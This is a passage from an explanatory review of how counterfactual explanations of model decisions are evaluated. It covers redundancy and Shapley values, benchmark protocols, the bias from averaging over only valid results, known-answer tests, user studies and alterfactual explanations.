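Albini and colleagues also prove that the two kinds of importance are equal when the counterfactuals are irreducible and the changes in each one share one unit of credit equally. For the refused applicant, suppose a program returns the counterfactuals "£45,000 income" and "£44,000 income and £8,000 debt". Income gets 1 from the first and 1/2 from the second, an average of 3/4. Debt gets 0 and 1/2, an average of 1/4. These averages are the normalised frequencies, and they equal the Shapley values of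 the decision when it is treated as a yes or no.

The proof relies on an irreducible counterfactual flipping the decision only when all its changes are present. The last change added therefore gets all the credit in every order the Shapley calculation considers. Each of the c changes comes last in 1/c of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/c. The equality fails when the counterfactual includes the spurious extra years. The first bank's three-change counterfactual would give each feature a normalised frequency of 1/3, while the Shapley values are 1/2 for income, 1/2 for debt and 0 for years.

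The algorithm used in the experiment doesn't guarantee irreducibility, because it abandons a branch as soon as undoing one change loses the new decision. Like pruning, it would keep all three changes for the lender with two address records. Boosted trees can learn such patterns, so some counterfactuals in the experiment may still have been reducible.

Even with irreducible counterfactuals, the frequencies depend on which features the search is allowed to change. If a mask prevents it from changing race, race gets an importance of zero, however much the model relies on it.

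### Fourteen methods under one protocol

Results from different papers are hard to compare because researchers use different models, data splits and definitions of the metrics. *CEL*, published in July 2026, tests 14 methods on 18 datasets, 13 for classification and five for predicting a number. It scales numeric features to between 0 and 1, divides the data into five parts, and tests on each part in turn after training on the rest. Each method explains the same two models, a linear model and a neural network. The density model that scores plausibility is trained on cases labelled with the explained model's predictions.

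No method was best at everything. Most of the methods that explain individual decisions always reached the target class, but CADEX, which adapts an adversarial attack, had moderate validity on mixed numerical and categorical data. CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals, and DiCE changed the fewest features. Both had lower plausibility than C-CHVAE and PPCEF, which uses a density model in its search. C-CHVAE was the fastest of the seven methods compared on classification, at 11.7 seconds on average. CEGP, which guides the search towards typical cases of the target class, took 474.4 seconds.

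PPCEF's high plausibility is unsurprising, since it searches for counterfactuals to which a density model assigns high probability, and the benchmark also scores them with a density model. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, complains more generally that researchers design methods to satisfy particular metrics, then show that the methods beat earlier ones on those metrics. He sees no clear guidelines for choosing a metric, apart from checking validity.

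Some of the clearest failures came from methods that look for one explanation to fit many people. AReS applies a single fixed change to everyone, which worked for only 17% of cases in the Adult data. GLANCE, which can use different changes for different groups, kept validity high. T-CREx also explains groups, but it rarely found counterfactuals, though the ones it found were closer and more plausible than GLANCE's.

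*CEL* compares methods much more fairly than separate papers do, but its main scores don't include redundancy. DiCE changes few features and other methods change more, but these scores can't show how many of those changes were needed to change the decision.

### Averages that leave out failures

A method that rarely succeeds, like T-CREx, can score well on proximity and sparsity because it succeeds only on easy cases. Suppose five refused applicants each need one change and five others each need four. A method that finds the fewest changes for all ten averages 2.5, while one that solves only the five easy cases averages one, even though it does no better for any applicant.

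Hvilshøj and colleagues, like Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, average every score except validity over valid counterfactuals only. The results for AR-LIME show how misleading this could be. On the Adult data, it had the fewest changes and no redundancy, but it returned a counterfactual for only 554 of the 1,000 people, and only 139 of those were valid.

Including the failures doesn't solve the problem, because a failed counterfactual may barely differ from the original input. Redelmeier and colleagues point out that the unchanged input gets the best possible distance if one ignores validity. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) reports that on one dataset the Glacier method had an average L1 distance of 4.1, compared with 9.9 for the paper's own method. But only 36% of Glacier's counterfactuals were valid, while the paper's method always succeeded. The distances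 alone don't show which method finds closer counterfactuals for the same cases.

*CONFEX* also leaves invalid counterfactuals out of its other scores, but it flags any method with a validity below 90% and lists separately how often each method returned nothing. Another safeguard is to compare methods only on cases that all of them solved. This still favours easy cases, but every method is scored on the same ones. Brughmans and colleagues keep the hard cases in the comparison by giving a method the worst rank when it fails.

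### Tests with a known answer

Another way to evaluate an explanation is to use a test whose correct answer is known in advance. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from those the trained model uses. The correct answer for a counterfactual explanation depends on the features the model uses.

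Arefeen and colleagues' experiments include artificial data in which the label is 1 if more than two of the values sin(X₁) to sin(X₅) exceed 0.5, and 0 otherwise. When they asked a language model to write counterfactuals for these data, they told it not to change unrelated variables unless strictly necessary. Features other than X₁ to X₅ are irrelevant to the labeling rule. But a classifier trained on the data might use such a feature, for example because it is correlated with one of the five. A counterfactual that changed that feature would then accurately reflect how the classifier behaves.

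*AttributionLab* (2023) makes the same objection to synthetic datasets in general, since nothing guarantees that a network will use the intended features. It therefore also uses networks whose workings the researchers design. The invented bank's formula is a very simple model of this kind, and anyone can see that it ignores the address.

For images, Hvilshøj and colleagues use a dataset called FakeMNIST, which contains pictures of handwritten digits with random labels. Ten pixels in the top left corner of each picture are coloured according to its label. A picture of a 7 might be labelled 2, and only the coloured pixels indicate this. A good counterfactual should recolour those pixels and leave the digit alone. A method that redraws the digit has changed something unrelated to the label, even if the result looks realistic. Using the digit, even as a suppressor variable, would do little to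 improve the classifier's predictions here, because the coloured pixels already determine the label.

Evaluators can also run a known-answer test on a real model by adding a column of invented values to the data and deleting it before each query. The search then sees a feature that the model never receives, so every change to it is spurious. Counting these changes requires no extra queries and shows whether the optimiser or the demand for realism is causing them. To detect changes caused by the demand for realism, the invented column has to be correlated with real features, as years at an address are with income. The test would miss unneeded changes to features that the model does use, such as the £2,000 debt cut paired with an income of £46,000.

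## What tests with people show

Finding out whether an unneeded change misleads readers takes an experiment, because metrics can't show what readers conclude from it. Researchers seldom run such experiments. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review in which only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users, and about 7% tested a specific property of the method.

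In an experiment, researchers can ask people to predict the model's decisions, learn a task of their own, choose an action, or rate how much they like the explanation. An explanation that helps with one of these may not help with the others.

### Predicting the model

Warren and colleagues asked 127 people to predict the decisions of an app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. The app uses five features: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, sex, and whether the person's stomach is full. Participants first made 40 predictions and saw the right answer after each one. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. Another group read a cause, for example that John was over the limit because he drank four units. The control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then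 made 40 more predictions without feedback.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Cause | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

These scores are modest, because half of the cases were over the limit and guessing would get about half right. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group, but not significantly better than the group that read causal explanations. Participants were much more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, so the ratings exaggerated the advantage of counterfactuals.

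Participants predicted more accurately when the question was about sex or a full stomach than when it was about weight or drinking time, whichever explanation they read. They improved with practice only on the questions about sex and a full stomach. Warren and colleagues suggest the number of possible values may explain this, since sex had two values in the materials and drinking time had 60.

Every counterfactual in this experiment changed exactly one feature, so none contained an unneeded change.

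In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of counterfactual on 252 people who imagined that a bank had refused them a loan. A point counterfactual gives one new value for each feature. A region gives a range for each feature and guarantees approval if every feature falls within its range. For one application, the point counterfactual set income at $854, while the region allowed any income from $412 to $1,013.

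People used this information to answer twelve questions. They had to pick the change most likely to win approval, predict the decision on a new application, and say which feature of an approved application was most likely to cause a refusal if it changed slightly. People who saw regions answered 9.24 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.46 for people who saw points. They also rated their own understanding higher, at 18.3 out of 25 compared with 13.5. Presenting the explanation as a table, sentences or a set of number lines made no significant difference to understanding, although people with number lines finished about two minutes sooner than people with sentences.

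Regions had a built-in advantage on some of these questions because a reader could check whether the new application fell within the ranges, but this ease of checking is also a reason to use them. For the invented bank that ignores addresses, a region could be "income £45,000 to £100,000, debt £0 to £10,000, any number of years at the address". From this, the applicant can learn that she doesn't need to stay at her address longer, which she can't learn from "£45,000 and seven years". VanNostrand and colleagues didn't test whether people draw that conclusion.

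### Learning a task

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, had people play a game in which they fed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grew after a good meal and shrank after a bad one. In the data behind the game, growth depended on the amount of plant 2, but only if the meal had one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 had no effect. Players had no prior beliefs about alien diets, so they had to learn these rules from the game.

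After every second round, players saw which meals would have worked better. One group saw the closest better meal, while the other saw a "plausible" one, which had to occur in the model's training data. Those data covered at most a third of the possible combinations, so a plausible meal was often further from what the player had chosen.

Kuhl and colleagues expected players to learn more from plausible meals, but players who saw the closest meals had larger packs in the last two of the 12 rounds. Over all 12 rounds, the groups didn't differ significantly. Both groups rated the feedback as equally helpful. Of the 100 people recruited, 74 passed the data quality checks.

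The players also had to name the relevant plants. Guessing would classify 2.5 of the five plants correctly on average. The closest group averaged 2.85, which was not significantly better than guessing. The plausible group averaged 3.21, which was significantly better than guessing but not significantly different from the closest group. The players with the larger packs had therefore learned to choose good meals but could not reliably say which plants made them good.

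This experiment comes close to testing the effect of irrelevant changes. If the closest better meal was missing from the data, the nearest available one could easily differ in plant 1 or plant 3 as well. Yet the plausible group did no worse than the other group at naming the irrelevant plants, with 3.18 correct against 3.13. This is weak evidence that extra changes do little harm to people's beliefs, because the plausible meals also involved larger changes to the plants that mattered, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that larger changes may have been harder to take in, or that a near miss motivated players more.

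Goyal and colleagues ran another learning test with the bird photographs from their work on swapping image regions. They taught 26 graduate students in machine learning to tell pairs of species apart. In each session, a student practised on nine photographs and then took a test on five. After a wrong answer in practice, some students saw the regions that a counterfactual would swap, such as the two birds' beaks. Others saw the region that Grad-CAM, a standard attribution method, rated most important for the predicted species. The rest learned only that they were wrong.

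Average test scores were 78.8% with counterfactuals, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 71.1% without an explanation. The advantage over no explanation was significant only at a confidence level of 87%, below the usual 95%, and the advantage over Grad-CAM only at 51%. Nine people who knew nothing about machine learning scored 72.4% with counterfactuals and 61.7% without. Scores were higher with counterfactuals in every comparison, but the experiment was too small to establish an effect. The test also measured knowledge of birds, and a student can learn to look at beaks without knowing what else the classifier uses.

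### What people like

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analysed ratings of 30 short scenarios by 196 of the 206 people who took part. One scenario told a woman who worked 20 hours a week that she needed a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. Participants rated their satisfaction with each explanation from 1 to 6, and also rated seven qualities, including feasibility, completeness and trust. Trust meant believing that the suggested changes would bring about the outcome.

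The seven ratings together accounted for about three quarters of the variation in satisfaction. With the other ratings held constant, an extra point for either feasibility or trust went with 0.36 of a point more satisfaction, and an extra point for completeness went with 0.17 of a point more. Without feasibility and trust, the other five ratings still accounted for 58% of the variation.

These figures are correlations between people's ratings, so they don't show what causes satisfaction. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), which presents the ratings, found that nearly all the qualities correlated with one another and suggests that people grade an explanation as a whole. Someone who likes an explanation may therefore rate it higher on every quality.

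The results don't suggest that people would rate an explanation lower for including a spurious change. A change that takes effort, such as staying at an address for four more years, could make the explanation seem less feasible. But the reader would have no reason to trust it less, since making all the changes does win approval, and a longer list might seem more complete. Domnich and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred explanations of everyday events that combined several causes, even when some of the added causes were false. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which people seemed to prefer counterfactuals with three or four changes. If people generally have this preference, asking them which explanation they like best could favour methods that leave spurious changes in.

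### Ratings against metrics

Liedeker and colleagues compared people's ratings directly with automatic metrics. They trained boosted trees on three datasets to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, which of seven weight categories a person belongs to, and whether a patient has heart disease. They then generated counterfactuals with CEGP, the method that guides its search towards typical cases of the target class. They grouped the valid ones into clusters with similar metric scores and sampled from every cluster, giving 30 counterfactuals about mushrooms, 30 about weight and 25 about heart disease.

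Each of the 167 participants rated 12 of these 85 counterfactuals, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. The five questions were whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. People tended to answer all five similarly, so Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into an overall score, which therefore reflects opinions of the prediction as well as the explanation.

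They then calculated seven metrics for each counterfactual:

- the number of changed features
- the total size of the changes
- closeness to the training data
- diversity, which is high when the changed features are unrelated to one another
- agreement of a second classifier
- overlap with SHAP
- the trust score

The trust score divides the counterfactual's distance from training cases in the nearest other class by its distance from those in its own class, so a counterfactual well inside the target class scores high. Despite its name, the score does not measure how much people trust the explanation.

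Across all 85 counterfactuals, the trust score was the only metric that correlated significantly with the overall score (r = 0.307), and it accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were weaker than 0.1.

The results conflicted across datasets. In the mushroom dataset, the number and size of the changes, diversity and closeness correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). In the weight dataset, diversity, the trust score and overlap with SHAP correlated positively with ratings (0.37 to 0.52). No correlation was significant for heart disease. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for weight.

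That conclusion holds only if higher numbers mean better ratings. The participants' scale ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so higher numbers meant worse ratings. The paper doesn't mention reversing the answers before calculating the correlations. If nobody reversed them, people preferred more changes for mushrooms, and counterfactuals with high trust scores tended to get worse ratings. The strength of the correlations is the same either way, but their direction is uncertain.

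Combining metrics did little to help predict people's ratings. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with several kinds of prediction model. Random forests did best, but on average they predicted the ratings of new counterfactuals less accurately than guessing the average rating would. For satisfaction on the heart disease data, the best reported result used three metrics and accounted for 33% of the variation. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse. The 33% probably overstates how well the metrics predict satisfaction, because it is the best of many attempts on only 25 counterfactuals.

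The study used only one method to generate counterfactuals. Its participants came from the general public, and experts might rate the counterfactuals differently. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more between a metric and people's ratings. The results therefore make it unlikely that any of the seven metrics could replace people's ratings, but some could still correlate moderately with them. The study also can't show whether people notice unneeded changes, because none of the metrics counts them.

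### Showing what makes no difference

Readers of a counterfactual may also wonder about the features that it doesn't mention. An alterfactual explanation is meant to tell them which features made no difference, by changing those features as much as possible while the decision stays the same. For the refused applicant, it might say that she would still have been refused after 40 years at her address. Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022), in *Alterfactual Explanations*, define it as an input a that solves

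$$\max_{a}\ d(x,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad M(a)=M(x),\quad d(a,B)=d(x,B)$$

where x is the factual input, M is the model's decision and B is the decision boundary. The last condition keeps a as far from the boundary as x was. A counterfactual moves towards the boundary and crosses it, while an alterfactual moves alongside it.

The definition of an alterfactual doesn't guarantee that the changed features are irrelevant. The invented bank gives the applicant a score of 0.2 with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £10,000. With an income of £50,000 and a debt of £50,000, she would get the same score and be just as far from approval. Since the definition asks for the largest possible change, it favours changing income and debt, the only features the bank uses, as well as the years at her address. It would be safer to change only features that a solver has proved free to vary, or at least to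 test each feature separately.

Mertes and colleagues tested the idea in 2022 with an imaginary detector of forged documents. It classified a document as forged if it had 50 words or fewer, or if it had 51 to 150 words on light or medium parchment. The document's year never affected the decision. Each of the 113 participants saw counterfactuals, alterfactuals, both or neither. They predicted the detector's decisions, then rated how relevant each feature was.

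People who saw only alterfactuals judged the relevance of features significantly better than every other group, but they didn't predict the model's decisions significantly better. Their advantage came from parchment colour, which matters only for some documents. The groups didn't differ significantly on the year, the one feature that was always irrelevant.

The groups were not fully random, because anyone who never opened an explanation counted as having seen none. The people who did open explanations may have been more attentive. The published statistics imply that only 45 people remained in the three explanation groups combined.

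People who saw both kinds of explanation did worse than those who saw only alterfactuals. Mertes and colleagues think the extra information overwhelmed these participants. The two explanations may also mislead when combined. For example, a document from 150 BC might have 40 words on dark parchment and be classified as forged. According to the counterfactual, it would pass as authentic with 51 words. According to the alterfactual, it would still count as forged if it were on light parchment and dated from AD 200. A reader might infer that colour doesn't matter and that 51 words are enough on any parchment, but the detector would classify a document with 51 words on light parchment as forged.

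Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, then generated alterfactuals for a real classifier, a network that tells ankle boots from sneakers in small grey photographs. They trained a second network to redraw each photograph under four requirements:

- The result must look like a real photograph, according to a third network that learns to spot fakes.
- The classifier must give it the same label as the original.
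- It must look as different from the original as possible.
- It must stay equally far from the decision boundary, which a simpler classifier approximates.

The alterfactuals kept the original label 96.2% of the time. They typically changed a shoe's colour or the width of a boot's shaft, whereas counterfactuals added or removed the shaft. Mertes and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged distance from the decision boundary doesn't prove that only irrelevant features changed.

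In the experiment, 131 people predicted the classifier's label for eight photographs, half of which it had mislabelled. Those who saw alterfactuals, alone or with counterfactuals, were significantly more accurate than those who saw only counterfactuals or no explanation. Adding alterfactuals to counterfactuals raised accuracy by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. But this time the groups didn't differ significantly in judging which features were relevant, perhaps because most people already know how boots differ from sneakers. Satisfaction was almost the same in all three explanation groups.

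The two experiments therefore found benefits on opposite measures. Participants in the 2024 experiment may also have predicted better partly because the pictures revealed the classifier's answer. They saw the explanations while predicting, and the training pushes each alterfactual to look like the class the classifier chose. If the classifier had mistaken a boot for a sneaker, the alterfactual would tend to look like a sneaker. A counterfactual also reveals the answer, but participants have to remember to pick the opposite class.

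### An experiment on spurious changes

None of these studies isolates the harm done by a spurious change. To do that, an experiment would have to show two groups the same counterfactual, with a spurious change added for one group.

Careful reading wouldn't protect the second group, because a spurious change looks exactly like a necessary one. An experiment can measure whether people assume a change is necessary or spurious.

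The alien game would suit this well, because plants 1 and 3 have no effect and players have no prior beliefs about them. It should use the growth rule itself instead of a trained model, so that these plants certainly make no difference. Three groups would play:

- One sees the closest better meal, with only the necessary changes.
- One sees the same meal with four more leaves of plant 1.
- One sees the closest better meal with a note that any amount of plant 1 would work equally well.

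The note matters because the extra leaves also draw attention to plant 1. If the second group is more likely than the third to believe that plant 1 is relevant, attention alone can't explain the difference. The comparison would also show whether a short statement about an irrelevant feature helps people more than leaving the feature out.

After the game, players would say which plants matter and predict how the pack would respond to pairs of meals that differ only in plant 1. To measure wasted effort, the researchers could charge players a small part of their bonus for each leaf and count how much each group spends on plant 1. By the usual calculation, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups takes about 64 people in each, so three groups would need roughly 190 people.

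Players should also rate how satisfying they found the feedback. If the second group spends more on a useless plant but is just as satisfied, satisfaction ratings can't be used to detect this kind of error.
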